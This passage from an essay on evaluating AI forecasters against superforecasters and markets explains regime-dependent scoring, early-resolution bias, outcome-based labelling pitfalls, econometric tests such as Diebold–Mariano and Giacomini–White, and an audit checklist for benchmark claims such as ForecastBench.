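If S and K answered different questions, the result also depends on whose errors the evaluator used to estimate difficulty. Suppose S answered a set that was 90% calm and K answered one that was 60% calm, so their raw scores are 0.060 and 0.110. A large group of other forecasters answered both sets, and the evaluator subtracts that group's average error on each question.

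| The other forecasters | S, adjusted | K, adjusted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All resemble S | 0 | −0.010 | K leads by 0.010 |
| Half resemble S, half K | −0.0025 | −0.005 | K leads by 0.0025 |
| All resemble K | −0.005 | 0 | S leads by 0.005 |

If the other forecasters resemble S, the adjustment gives the lead K would have if both had answered K's questions, and if they resemble K, it gives the lead S would have if both had answered S's. Most of the forecasters in ForecastBench's regression are AI models. If these models share a weakness in turbulent periods, the regression will count their extra errors as question difficulty, and human forecasters who answered in a turbulent period will look better than they would have in a calm one. The evaluator needs to score calm and turbulent periods separately, then decide which mix of the two matters.

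Model rankings can change between calm and turbulent periods. *Risk-Sensitive Specialist Routing for Volatility Forecasting* (2026) compared models that predict how much the prices of six assets will fluctuate. In quiet markets, a type of neural network called a GRU won most often for all six. In volatile markets, two more traditional statistical models, GARCH-t and FIGARCH, were the strongest. The paper's own method, which switches between specialised models, had about 24% less error in volatile markets than a benchmark that follows the recent best performer.

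Turbulence can also widen an existing lead. In *Nonlinear and Heavy-Tailed Predictability in Transition-Energy Financial Markets* (2026), every model did much worse during crises, but the paper's nonlinear method beat the others by more during crises than during the recovery after the pandemic. Both papers study numerical models of financial markets, so we can't infer from them whether language models resemble S or K.

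### Different years and different kinds of question

ForecastBench is an extreme case of people and AI systems forecasting under different conditions. Its superforecasters' forecasts date from 21 July 2024, the day Joe Biden withdrew from the American presidential race. By August 2026, according to Dominus, 57 of the 90 market questions in that round had resolved, while AI systems had answered up to 3,076 resolved market questions from 33 rounds. The AI systems' results therefore average over many different conditions, while the superforecasters' results depend heavily on what happened after a single date. This problem is separate from the drift in the benchmark's scale.

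Scores depend on the kind of question as well as the date. A forecaster can usually estimate a data series' normal rate of change from its long record, but a one-off political event has no such record. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, about two months before one first ranked above them on market questions. In June, an evaluator could have concluded that AI systems had caught up with superforecasters or that they had not, depending on the type of question chosen.

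However, the two labels don't neatly separate routine events from novel ones. Good Judgment points out that ForecastBench's market questions include whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Historical data help a great deal with both. Conversely, a data series can suddenly move outside its historical range.

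### Short horizons and old training data

Conditions rarely change between calm and turbulent while a short question is open. Suppose a calm period has a 2% chance of ending each month. The chance that it ends before a question resolves is then about 0.5% for a one-week question and about 22% for a one-year question. A test made of short questions therefore mostly measures how well forecasters recognise present conditions.

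In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) gives two contrasting questions. Assuming that nothing changes is a safe way to predict whether Scotland will declare independence by the end of the month, but a risky way to predict whether Vladimir Putin will be president of Russia at the end of 2030.

A language model may also have learned its usual rates from an earlier period. If change was rare in the years its training data cover, a model without access to news will tend to keep forecasting 3% after the rate has risen to 30%. FutureSearch warns that the models it evaluated have training cutoffs ranging from June 2025 to May 2026. Newer models' training data include more about the situation in spring 2026, which helps them search for the right things even if the data don't include the outcomes. A newer model can therefore score better because its training data are more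 recent, even if it isn't a better forecaster in general.

*LLM as Forecasting Planner* (2026) tests numerical forecasts on several data series, including a count of people receiving aid. A surge put that series' test period four standard deviations above its training data, and even Chronos, a specialised forecasting model that doesn't read text, made very large errors. When Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model from 2024, had to produce the numbers itself, it did worst in the two most volatile domains, security and health. Its errors stayed within bounds in steadier domains such as agriculture and traffic. The paper proposes having the forecasting model generate the numbers and the language model choose between them. The language model results come from one small, old model, and its problem was partly with the scale of the numbers.

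Developers can also write an assumption of calm conditions into a system's instructions. The prompt that Metaculus gives its own bots for yes-or-no questions includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo "since the world changes slowly most of the time". This is good advice in most months, but in a crisis it could make a model look unable to adapt when it was only following its instructions. An evaluator should therefore test the model with and without that sentence.

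### Questions that resolve early

Scoring questions as soon as they resolve creates a bias of its own. Suppose a test has 100 questions, each about whether an event will happen by year-end, and 20 of the events will happen. A question can resolve "yes" on the day the event happens, but "no" only at the deadline. Halfway through the year, 10 questions may have resolved, all of them "yes".

| Forecast on every question | Brier score halfway, 10 questions | Brier score at year-end, 100 questions |
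|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.32 |

The forecaster who always says 60% is far ahead in July and far behind in December. Subtracting a market's error from the forecaster's doesn't correct this. If the market price was 20% on every question, the forecaster appears to beat the market by 0.48 halfway through but loses to it by 0.16 at the end.

Questions about whether something will last have the opposite bias. A question about whether a minister will still be in office at year-end can resolve early only as "no". Turbulence makes either bias worse, because more questions resolve early and count toward interim scores while the uneventful ones are still open.

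The remedy is to include a question only after its deadline has passed, even if it resolved months earlier. This delays the results, and the delay is long for questions with distant deadlines. In the superforecasters' round, 33 market questions had not resolved after two years, and they may well differ from the 57 that had.

ForecastBench's dataset questions resolve on fixed dates, so "yes" answers don't arrive first. But the shortest questions still resolve first, and early rankings can change. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, which uses only dataset questions. By mid-April, Good Judgment found that three of them had fallen below the superforecasters as more questions resolved. Good Judgment calls this noise in a small sample. The Forecasting Research Institute's own analysis suggests that early rankings are fairly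 stable, and by July, 17 entries were above the superforecasters on that leaderboard.

### The claim that AI looks backward

Good Judgment quotes its chief executive, Warren Hatch, as arguing that when data are sparse and conditions are changing, "machines are backward looking by definition". The company has a commercial interest in this claim.

The argument has some force, because a language model learns from past text, and a system that relies on base rates will be slow to adjust when they no longer apply. But people learn from the past too, and the best AI systems search current news before they forecast. De Neufville describes an agent that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. He works with the company that built the agent, so these are favourable examples, but they show that a forecasting system can use more than its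 training data.

To tell whether AI does relatively worse in turbulent periods, an evaluator has to compare it with people or markets in both calm and turbulent periods and see whether the gap changes. If everyone's score worsens by the same amount, turbulence hasn't affected AI's score more than the others'.

### The Financial Times test on interest rates

The *Financial Times* compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. The test included controls to stop the AI from using later information. Good Judgment, which supplied the superforecasters, reports that the AI matched the market. Harford, a columnist at the same newspaper, also reports that AI systems are no better or worse than the market on these decisions.

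This is probably because the system relied on market prices. For example, a week before the September 2025 meeting, it listed a futures-based tracker and Polymarket as its starting points. The newspaper concluded that the system lacked the judgement to identify where the market was wrong.

Good Judgment stresses the September 2025 meeting, when the Fed cut rates. The superforecasters held at 100% for a cut, the market was in the low 90s, and the AI fell below 90% before moving closer to the others. These differences are small. If the market was at 92%, its Brier score was 0.0064, against 0 for the superforecasters. Moving from 92% to 100% also improves the expected score only if the true probability is above 96%.

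The Fed meets eight times a year, so the test can have included only about 14 meetings. Many daily forecasts about the same meeting add little independent evidence. There was also little room to beat the market. Angelo (2026), in *Kalshi maintains a 'perfect forecast record' in predicting Fed rate decisions*, reports on a study in which that market did better than professional forecasters. Most importantly, Good Judgment's account doesn't separate calm meetings from turbulent ones, so an AI that ties with the market overall could be better than it at one kind of meeting and worse at the other.

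Good Judgment has more evidence that its forecasters beat markets on interest rates. In *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, Karvetski, who works for Good Judgment, compared the company's superforecasters with Polymarket on 25 meetings of four central banks. Averaged by meeting, the superforecasters scored 0.102 and Polymarket 0.126 (lower is better). The comparison uses 1,756 daily forecasts, but they concern only 25 decisions. With that many meetings, there would be an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.024 only if the gap's standard deviation across meetings were about 0.043 or less. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* also cites a *Financial Times* finding that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than futures markets on Fed decisions in 2024–2025.

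If these results hold up, an AI that follows the market will trail the superforecasters on interest rates in both calm and turbulent periods.

### The bank failures of March 2023

Good Judgment's example of turbulence is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March 2023, twelve days before a Fed decision. According to the company, futures traders swung towards betting that the Fed would stop raising rates, while the superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and turned out to be right.

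Prices on the prediction market Kalshi show how fast opinion changed. The first three rows come from Kalshi's *Banking chaos scrambles all Fed projections* (2023), and the last comes from its *Fed rate projections stabilize after wild week*.

| | No rise | Rise of half a point or more |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, before the collapse | 1% | 57% |
| Sunday morning | 3% | 31% |
| Monday morning | 30% | 6% |
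| After the next inflation report | 13% | 3% |

The Fed raised rates by a quarter of a point. The market's Brier score on whether rates would rise at all went from 0.0001 on Thursday to 0.09 on Monday, then fell to 0.017. Traders also raised their estimate of the chance of a rate cut later in 2023 from 16% to 49%, but the Fed did not cut rates that year.

This fits the idea that the market overreacted, but it is weak evidence. An event with a 30% chance fails to happen 70% of the time. If the superforecasters had put the chance of a rise at 95%, the outcome would be only about 1.4 times as likely under their forecast as under the market's (0.95/0.70). If the Fed had paused, the superforecasters' steadiness would have been a failure to adapt.

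No AI system took part, and the forecasters who changed their minds included human experts. *Goldman Sachs says Fed will hit the brakes on interest rate hikes* (Anstey and Reynolds, 2023) reported that Goldman expected the Fed to hold off because of the collapse. Soon after Goldman's report, the chance of no rise on Kalshi jumped from 3% to 26%. On Good Judgment Open, Good Judgment's public site, a crowd of 94 people finished at 81% for a rise, below Kalshi's later 87%.

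Good Judgment infers that an AI anchored to market prices would have moved with them. That is probably right for a system that copies prices, such as the one in the *Financial Times* test, but it doesn't follow for a system that forecasts independently. An evaluator could check whether an AI's forecasts would move the same way without market prices by hiding the prices from it and testing it on similar episodes.

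### Differences between subjects

If AI struggles where events are hard to extrapolate, one might expect it to do worse on politics than on subjects with plenty of data. The Polymarket test by Li and colleagues gives a mixed picture. These are Brier scores on questions that resolved after the assumed training cutoff:

| Subject | Questions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
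|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 115 | 0.126 | 0.123 | 0.129 |
| Cryptocurrency | 178 | 0.176 | 0.164 | 0.165 |
| Politics | 64 | 0.183 | 0.179 | 0.219 |
| Geopolitics | 34 | 0.147 | 0.102 | 0.229 |

All three models did well on weather. Their geopolitics scores differ widely, but there were only 34 geopolitics questions. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, each model's average has a standard error of about 0.04. The models had no access to news, which matters most where conditions change quickly. Without human or market scores on these questions, a poor result may only mean that the subject was hard for everyone.

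In the same test, Li and colleagues used trading volume as a sign of how prominent an event was. Before the cutoff, the Claude models did at least as well on prominent events as on obscure ones, but after it they did worse on the prominent ones. The models may be worse at forecasting major new events, or heavily traded questions may simply be more uncertain. The average correlation between the models' errors also rose, from 0.42 before the cutoff to 0.62 after it, so combining several models would give less protection against a surprise than their number suggests.

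In an earlier test by Lu, which used questions from the summer of 2024, eleven of the twelve models scored better on politics than on economics, contrary to the expected pattern. Each subject had more than 80 questions. Lu suggests that the economic questions were awkward for language models because many of the questions divided a number's possible values into ranges.

The spring 2026 Metaculus contest compared a team of bots with human Pros. The bot team led the Pros by 3.47 points on numeric questions but trailed by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and 5.02 on multiple-choice ones. These results would be consistent with AI being relatively better with numbers, but there were only 21 continuous numeric questions and 9 multiple-choice ones, and Metaculus advises against relying on the differences.

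### AI successes on new events

Recent results make it unlikely that AI forecasters have a large general weakness with new events. Cassi AI's system outscored the superforecasters on market questions, which the Forecasting Research Institute considers notable because these questions often need judgement about one-off events. On the whole benchmark, the institute could not distinguish the system from the superforecasters (one-sided p = 0.41). Metaculus's bots also nearly tied with the Pros on questions about current events in spring and summer 2026. In the individual rankings, Pros took six of the top ten places in the summer, down from nine in the spring, according to Wilson.

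But the answer to a new question can be that nothing changed. FutureSearch examined a set of wins in its own evaluation and found that most were correct "no" forecasts on questions with deadlines. Doubting that something will happen in time is a real skill, but forecaster S also does it well. Success on such questions doesn't show how a system would do if events suddenly started to meet their deadlines. An evaluator can't fix this by keeping only the questions on which something changed, because that would reward anyone who always predicts change.

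Some evidence suggests that AI can adapt to changing conditions in financial markets. Standard models often fail when markets are under stress, and *Regime-aware financial volatility forecasting via in-context learning* (2026) tests whether language models can adjust by learning from examples in their prompts. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), reports that a language model without extra training beat classical methods at forecasting volatility across market regimes, though the study it cites did not isolate the cause.

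AI progress has been unusually fast, and Alexander reports that the best human forecasters and the best AI systems have both underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, before the year ended. It did, which gives that forecast a Brier score of 0.9025. Some experts think such misses are just bad luck. If they instead come from relying too much on the usual pace of change, then human forecasters have this bias as well as AI systems.

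## Testing whether skill holds when conditions change

To find out whether a forecaster's skill holds when conditions change, an evaluator has to sort the questions into calm and turbulent ones, score each group, and test whether the gap between forecasters differs between the two groups. A careless choice of labels can invalidate the group scores and the test.

### Labelling questions at forecast time

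The label may use only information that was public on the forecast date. For financial questions, an evaluator might label a date turbulent if implied volatility, the size of future price swings that option prices suggest, is above the 80th percentile of the previous ten years. For conflict questions, the label could compare the number of violent incidents in the last three months with the usual number over the two years before. For market questions, it could be based on how far the price is from 50%, which Dominus used to group ForecastBench questions, though this measures the uncertainty of one question rather than the state of the world.

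The evaluator should fix the cutoff before looking at any scores and use the data as they stood when the forecasts were made. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, warns that statistical agencies keep revising figures such as GDP, so a number downloaded today may differ from the one forecasters saw. Official recession dates are unsuitable labels because a committee usually announces them months later. The label also shouldn't depend on the forecasts being compared, or a forecaster could move awkward questions from one group to the other by changing an answer.

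With labels like these, forecasts that resolve at the start of a crisis usually fall in the calm group. Forecasts made a week before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed would probably count as calm, even if they resolved in the middle of the panic. This is appropriate, because anyone relying on those forecasts would also have thought times were calm. A forecaster who fails to see a crisis coming therefore gets a worse score in the calm group.

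### Why labelling by outcome fails

Scoring forecasters only on the crises, coups and crashes that happened favors those who overpredict such events. Suppose 5% of the events in a test happen. A calibrated forecaster gives every event a 5% chance, and an alarmist gives every event 60%. The alarmist scores better on the events that happened but worse on the full test.

| | Alarmist, 60% | Calibrated, 5% |
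|---|---|---|
| Brier score on the events that happened | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| Brier score on the events that didn't | 0.36 | 0.0025 |
| Brier score on all questions | 0.35 | 0.0475 |

The alarmist looks far better when forecasters are judged only on the events that happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) is named after this problem, in which forecasters whom the public judges only after disasters do best by always predicting disaster. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that such forecasters face no penalty for exaggerating, because nobody checks the forecast if the disaster doesn't come.

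If a question's label is already fixed when the forecaster answers, the expected Brier score is still (f − q)² + q(1 − q), as derived earlier, so the honest report f = q is still best within each group. Selecting only the events that happened changes q to 1 for every question in the group, so the best report becomes 100%.

Scoring forecasters only on extreme outcomes can rank a well-informed forecast below a deliberately biased one. Lerch and colleagues simulated a partly predictable quantity and compared three forecasts of it. The first used all the available information, the second always gave the long-run average, and the third added a large constant to the first. Over all cases, their mean squared errors were 0.67, 0.99 and 6.96, respectively. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the errors were 2.12, 4.30 and 1.61, so the biased forecast had the lowest error.

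Scoring only extreme outcomes also reversed the ranking of two models in real forecasts of American economic growth from 1985 to 2011. For the current quarter, a model that let its parameters and volatility change over time had an average error score of 0.292, against 0.330 for a simpler one with constant volatility. When Lerch and colleagues kept only the quarters with very low growth, about a tenth of the total, the simpler model was slightly ahead, at 0.654 against 0.659. When they kept only the quarters with high inflation, all four models in the study appeared, absurdly, to forecast better a year ahead than for the current quarter.

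### Threshold-weighted scores

Someone who cares mostly about extremes can still emphasise them, as long as the weights depend on the threshold in the question and not on what happened. Suppose forecasters give the probability that inflation will exceed each of several levels z. A threshold-weighted score is

Σ w(z) × (p_z − o_z)²,

where p_z is the probability of exceeding z, o_z is 1 if inflation exceeds it and 0 if not, and w(z) is a weight that the evaluator chose beforehand. For a full probability distribution, an integral over all values of z replaces the sum. With equal weights, the integral is the continuous ranked probability score, a standard score for numerical forecasts and the one behind the growth figures above.

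Suppose the evaluator gives a weight of 1 to the thresholds of 6% and 8% and ignores the rest. The true chances of exceeding them are 5% and 1%. An honest forecaster expects a score of 0.0475 + 0.0099 = 0.057. An alarmist who says 60% and 30% expects 0.350 + 0.094 = 0.444. The alarmist does worse (lower scores are better) because every forecast counts, including those made before ordinary years. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the deliberately wrong forecast again came last on a threshold-weighted score for high outcomes, at 0.575 against 0.018 for the well-informed one.

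Weighting scores toward extreme outcomes doesn't add evidence about them when there is little. Lerch and colleagues found that weighting generally did little to help tests detect real differences. When no outcome passes the threshold, the forecaster who gave extremes the lowest probability wins regardless of skill. For example, if an event has a 3% chance on each of 20 independent questions, there is a 54% chance that it never happens. In that case, a forecaster who said 1% beats one who correctly said 3%.

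A single yes-or-no question has no threshold to weight, so the evaluator would have to ask about several thresholds for the same quantity.

### Reweighting to the conditions a user expects

Once the questions have labels, the evaluator should report each forecaster's score in each regime. Users can then combine the scores to suit their own circumstances:

expected score = share of calm questions × calm score + share of turbulent questions × turbulent score.

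In the earlier example, the status-quo forecaster S scores 0.01 lower (better) than the change-watcher K on calm questions and 0.04 higher (worse) on turbulent ones. They tie when 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01) = 80% of the questions are calm. This break-even share is worth publishing because users often know whether they expect the share of calm questions to be above or below it, even if they can't give an exact figure.

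Reweighting makes results less certain when the user's conditions are rare in the test. For example, a test might have 950 calm questions and 50 turbulent ones, with paired differences that have a standard deviation of 0.10 in calm periods and 0.20 in turbulent ones.

| Mix of questions | S − K | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| As in the test, 95% calm | −0.0075 | 0.0034 |
| User's expected mix, 70% calm | +0.005 | 0.0088 |

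On the test's mix, S has a statistically significant lead. On the user's mix, K is slightly ahead, but the standard error is 2.6 times as large because 30% of the result now depends on 50 questions.

Reweighting also assumes that the turbulent questions in the test resemble the ones the user will face. For example, a forecaster's score on questions from a banking panic may be a poor guide to its accuracy during a pandemic.

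### Testing whether the gap changes

To test whether turbulence changes the gap between two forecasters, the evaluator can regress the paired score differences on the label:

D = α + β × T + error,

where D is S's Brier score minus K's on a question, and T is 1 for turbulent questions and 0 for calm ones. For S and K, α is −0.01, the gap in calm periods, and β is +0.05, the amount by which the gap shifts in turbulence. Adding them gives the turbulent gap of +0.04.

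The test of whether skill holds up is β, the shift in the gap between regimes. Finding a significant gap in one regime but not the other doesn't show that conditions matter, though this is a common mistake. The gap may be the same size in both, with too few questions in one of them to detect it. In the test above, β has a standard error of 0.028, so an estimated shift of 0.05 has a p-value of about 0.08 even with 1,000 questions. Detecting a true shift of that size four times out of five would take about 130 turbulent questions, even if all of them were independent.

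When the forecasters answered different questions, the evaluator can add an interaction term to the fixed-effects regression, like the earlier one for AI forecasters on data-series questions. The term applies only when K answers a turbulent question, and it is −0.05 because turbulence improves K's score by 0.05 relative to S's. Estimating it requires forecasters who bridge questions within each regime as well as between regimes. If nobody answered both S's and K's turbulent questions, the evaluator can't tell from the data which of the two did better on them.

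A nonzero β can also come from the scale of the scores alone. If one forecaster's error is always 10% larger than another's, the gap is 0.003 when the better one scores 0.03 and 0.021 when the better one scores 0.21. The gap grows sevenfold although relative skill hasn't changed, so the evaluator should also check the ratio of the average scores. Scale can't change which forecaster is ahead, so it can't by itself explain the reversal between S and K.

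Testing whether a statistical model's forecasting skill has changed requires comparing its scores, not just checking whether its parameters have changed. Rossi shows with simple examples that breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in its forecasting performance, and concludes that evaluators should examine performance directly.

### Three tests from econometrics

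Economists have compared forecasts in unstable conditions for decades, and three of their tests suit this problem. All three use a series of score differences in time order. If a benchmark has many questions in each forecasting round, evaluators should average the differences within each round and treat that average as one observation.

The Diebold–Mariano test, from 1995, checks whether two forecasters are equally accurate on average. Its statistic is

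t = √n × D̄ / σ̂,

where n is the number of rounds, D̄ is the average difference and σ̂² estimates the variance, including the correlation between nearby rounds. Values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level. The correction for correlation matters when forecast periods overlap. Suppose an evaluator holds 100 weekly rounds of four-week forecasts, so that each round shares some news with the three before it. The average difference is 0.010 and the variance within the series is 0.0016. If the covariances with the previous three rounds are 0.0012, 0.0008 and 0.0004, then

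σ̂² = 0.0016 + 2 × (0.0012 + 0.0008 + 0.0004) = 0.0064.

The statistic is 10 × 0.010/0.08 = 1.25. Without the correction it would have been 2.5, a false sign of a clear winner.

The test assumes that the average difference and its correlations are stable over time, so differences in opposite directions can cancel out, as they do for S and K when 80% of the questions are calm. Rossi gives a real example from forecasts of American inflation by the Federal Reserve and a survey of professionals. Both sets of forecasts were too low in the 1970s and too high for a long time afterwards. A traditional test, which averages over the whole period, did not detect bias in either set, with p-values of 0.81 and 0.80. Repeating the test in moving windows detected bias in both.

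Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, proposed testing whether anyone could have predicted, when the forecasts were made, which forecaster would do better. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) compares this test with the Diebold–Mariano test by writing both as regressions. Diebold–Mariano regresses the score differences on a constant alone, while Giacomini–White adds variables that were known beforehand, such as earlier score differences. A regime label can be one of these variables.

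To compute the test for one-step-ahead forecasts, the evaluator takes the series of score differences and creates a second series by multiplying each difference by the label T. If nobody could have predicted the winner, both series should average zero. The evaluator combines the two averages into one statistic, allowing for their variances and covariance, and compares it with a chi-square distribution. With two series, the 5% critical value is 5.99.

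For the 1,000 questions above, treated as independent, the statistic is 11.3. This is highly significant, but 9.4 of it comes from S's lead in calm periods and only 1.9 from K's lead in turbulent ones. A rejection doesn't show that the gap changes, because the winner is also predictable when one forecaster is always slightly better. *Conditional Method Confidence Set* (2025) makes the related criticism that a rejection doesn't show which state of the world the difference lies in, and it tests each state separately instead. β is easier to interpret when the question is whether skill holds up.

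Giacomini and White's approach is more useful for choosing a forecaster. They suggest using the fitted regression to predict the next score difference, then picking the forecaster predicted to do better. With S and K, this means using S when the label is calm and K when it is turbulent. If 80% of questions are calm, each forecaster alone scores 0.080, but switching between them scores 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.072.

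Giacomini and White note that leaving a relevant variable out of the test can hide a real difference, while adding irrelevant ones weakens the test. They designed it for statistical models that are re-estimated on a limited span of recent data, a description that fits language models only loosely. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, argue that the test's null hypothesis can't be true when models are re-estimated on a rolling window, and that the approach can give substantially wrong error rates in tests of average accuracy.

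The fluctuation test in Giacomini and Rossi's *Model Selection and Forecast Comparison in Unstable Environments* (2007) needs no labels. It divides the sum of the score differences in a moving window of m rounds by σ̂√m, plots the result over time, and checks whether the plot ever crosses a boundary. The boundary is farther from zero than ±1.96 because the test checks many windows.

Suppose S leads by 0.01 in each of the first 80 rounds, K leads by 0.04 in each of the last 20, and σ̂ is 0.05. The average difference over all 100 rounds is zero, so the Diebold–Mariano statistic is also zero. With a window of 20 rounds, the fluctuation statistic reaches (20 × 0.04)/(0.05 × √20) = 3.6 in the final window, above the 5% boundary of about 3.2.

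Rossi applied the test to forecasts of the pound-dollar exchange rate. Over the whole period, a forecast of no change had a slightly lower mean squared error than a forecast based on interest rates, 0.0245 against 0.0249. But the interest-rate forecast was better in the mid-1980s, which can't be seen from the whole-period averages.

The result depends on the choice of window. If K's lead had been twice as large but had lasted only 5 rounds, with S ahead in the other 15 rounds of the window, the statistic would have been only 1.1. *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (2024) addresses such brief episodes and notes that very short windows involve their own trade-off between false alarms and missed differences. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) scans intervals of unknown length instead of fixing one window. Giacomini and Rossi offer another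 test for a single large switch, which tries every possible date for the switch and can estimate when it happened.

Because the fluctuation test uses one variance for the whole period, it can also give a false alarm if the differences merely become noisier in a crisis. It finds the unusual window only after the forecasts have been scored. Rossi notes that such changes are easier to detect in hindsight than in real time, when detecting them would be most useful. A window that the test picks out is a reason to define a forecast-time label and try it on new questions, but it isn't yet evidence that K will do better in the next crisis.

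| Test | What it can show | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Diebold–Mariano | One forecaster was better on average | A stable average difference and a correction for overlapping forecasts |
| Giacomini–White | Information available at forecast time predicts who will do better | Well-chosen variables and forecasts based on a limited span of data |
| Fluctuation test | One forecaster was better during some part of the period | A suitable window and a stable variance |

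### Thousands of questions, one crisis

None of these tests can make up for a shortage of crises. Thousands of questions may cover only one or two changes of regime, and questions from the same crisis share causes. The design effect therefore applies here too, with each episode of turbulence forming one group of related questions.

Suppose K's average lead in turbulent periods is 0.04 but varies from crisis to crisis with a standard deviation of 0.06. A test with 1,000 questions from one crisis would measure K's lead in that crisis with a standard error of about 0.006 if the questions were otherwise independent. The same result has a standard error of 0.06 as an estimate of K's lead in crises generally. Detecting a lead of 0.04 with 80% power would take about 18 crises, however many questions each one supplied. ForecastBench held its first round in July 2024, so it can't have covered nearly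 that many.

Which forecaster is more accurate can depend on the phase, even within one crisis. According to Rossi, the Federal Reserve and professional forecasters were both roughly right about American growth in the years before the 2007–09 recession. When it came, the professionals underestimated its severity more than the Federal Reserve did. Afterwards, the Federal Reserve overestimated the recovery more than the professionals did. An evaluation that stopped in early 2009 would have suggested that the Federal Reserve was the better forecaster, which the following years contradicted.

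With very few episodes, an evaluator should report each one separately and not calculate a p-value for turbulence in general. A regression with thousands of rows can make the evidence look stronger than a simple count of episodes would. By chance, K would lead an equally skilled forecaster in two crises out of two a quarter of the time, and in five out of five about 3% of the time.

### Finding more episodes

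Covering several domains is the most practical way to get more changes of regime. Banking panics, epidemics, wars and changes of government often happen at different times, so each domain should have its own label. But the episodes aren't always separate, since Paleka and colleagues observe that an event like the COVID-19 pandemic is likely to affect virtually every question with real-world relevance. Averaging across domains can also hide that a forecaster adapts well to wars but badly to financial crises.

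Long backtests, in which a system answers questions about past events, can cover many crises. Testing language models this way carries a serious risk of leakage because their training data may include the outcomes, and the safe period after a new model's training cutoff is short. Backtests are more useful for simple statistical rules, whose designers can limit them to the data available at each date. An evaluator could run a status-quo rule and an adaptive rule on several decades of data to see which labels predict a change in the gap between their scores, and how much that change varies between crises. The results would help in planning the test of the AI systems but wouldn't show how those systems would perform.

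In a simulated world, an evaluator can change conditions as often as they want. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, to study forecasts of cause and effect. Researchers can replay a game many times from the same saved position to see the range of outcomes, and can change one thing at a time. An evaluator could use the same method to test whether forecasters adapt, by starting a war in half of the copies and comparing forecasters' scores between the two halves. Replays also give a close estimate of each event's true probability q, so the evaluator could measure (f − q)² directly for each forecast f and remove most of the luck from the scores.

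Results from games may not carry over to real crises, which are harder to forecast and may change the world in ways that no game's rules allow. Alexander suggests that the gaps between types of forecast may carry over better than the scores themselves. That is plausible but untested for calm and turbulent periods, so a forecaster that adapts in Freeciv still needs to be tested on real events.

### A specimen results table

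A report on S and K might look like the table below, which continues the invented example. Above the table, the evaluator would state the labelling rule and the date it was fixed. The 50 turbulent questions come from two episodes, which have separate rows because their results differ. The intervals are too narrow, especially for turbulent periods, because they are calculated as if the questions were independent. With more episodes, the evaluator could resample whole episodes to get realistic intervals.

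| Conditions at forecast time | Questions | S | K | S − K | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 950 | 0.040 | 0.050 | −0.010 | −0.016 to −0.004 |
| Turbulent, both episodes | 50 | 0.240 | 0.200 | +0.040 | −0.015 to 0.095 |
| – Banking panic | 30 | 0.260 | 0.190 | +0.070 | −0.002 to 0.142 |
| – Epidemic | 20 | 0.210 | 0.215 | −0.005 | −0.093 to 0.083 |
| Shift in the gap, β | 1,000 | | | +0.050 | −0.006 to 0.106 |
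| Test's own mix, 95% calm | 1,000 | 0.050 | 0.0575 | −0.0075 | −0.014 to −0.001 |
| User's expected mix, 70% calm | 1,000, reweighted | 0.100 | 0.095 | +0.005 | −0.012 to 0.022 |
| Break-even mix, 80% calm | 1,000, reweighted | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0 | −0.012 to 0.012 |

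## Checking a claim that AI forecasts better than people

Most people who have to judge AI forecasters will decide how much to believe a headline, a leaderboard or a company's announcement without running an evaluation themselves. They can turn the methods in the earlier sections into a short audit of such claims.

### An audit in six steps

1. Write down the exact claim, including which people the AI was compared with and whether they worked alone or as a team.
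2. Check whether both sides answered the same questions, on the same date, with the same information.
3. If they didn't, find out how the evaluator estimated difficulty, and which forecasters or prices link the two sides.
4. See whether the result survives a different mix of question types, and whether it covers both calm and turbulent periods.
5. Ask whether the AI could have learned any outcomes before it forecast them.
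6. Count how many entries the developers or the benchmark tried, including the ones nobody mentions.

The first step needs the most care, because "better than people" can mean better than a typical expert, better than the best team, or better than a market. Suppose a typical expert's expected Brier score is 0.03 above the best achievable, with 0.01 coming from mistakes that all the experts share and 0.02 from the expert's individual mistakes. Averaging ten experts' forecasts cuts the second part to 0.002, so the team is only 0.012 above the best achievable score. An AI that is 0.02 above the best achievable score beats the typical expert by 0.01 but loses to the team by 0.008, so its developer could truthfully report that it beats human forecasters while its critics truthfully report that it loses to them.

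A claim of parity also needs a margin, chosen before the test.

### The July 2024 superforecaster round

The best-known recent claim compares AI systems with superforecasters who answered ForecastBench questions in July 2024. Karger and colleagues designed that round as a matched comparison, drawing the 200 questions for people from the 1,000 they gave to AI models. Only the models got questions about combinations of two events, which made up half of their set. The researchers produced the questions ten days before the forecasts were due, to leave time to survey people. AI teams get their questions only 24 hours before the deadline, so that they can't easily answer by hand.

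Forecasters gave one probability for each market question they answered and eight for each dataset question, for dates from a week to ten years ahead. According to Dominus, 90 of the 200 questions were market questions, and 39 superforecasters took part. Good Judgment, which had no part in the design, understands that the researchers assigned three superforecasters to each question but that about eight answered. If so, the average participant gave about 200 probabilities in ten days at most. ForecastBench uses the median of the superforecasters' answers as its human standard.

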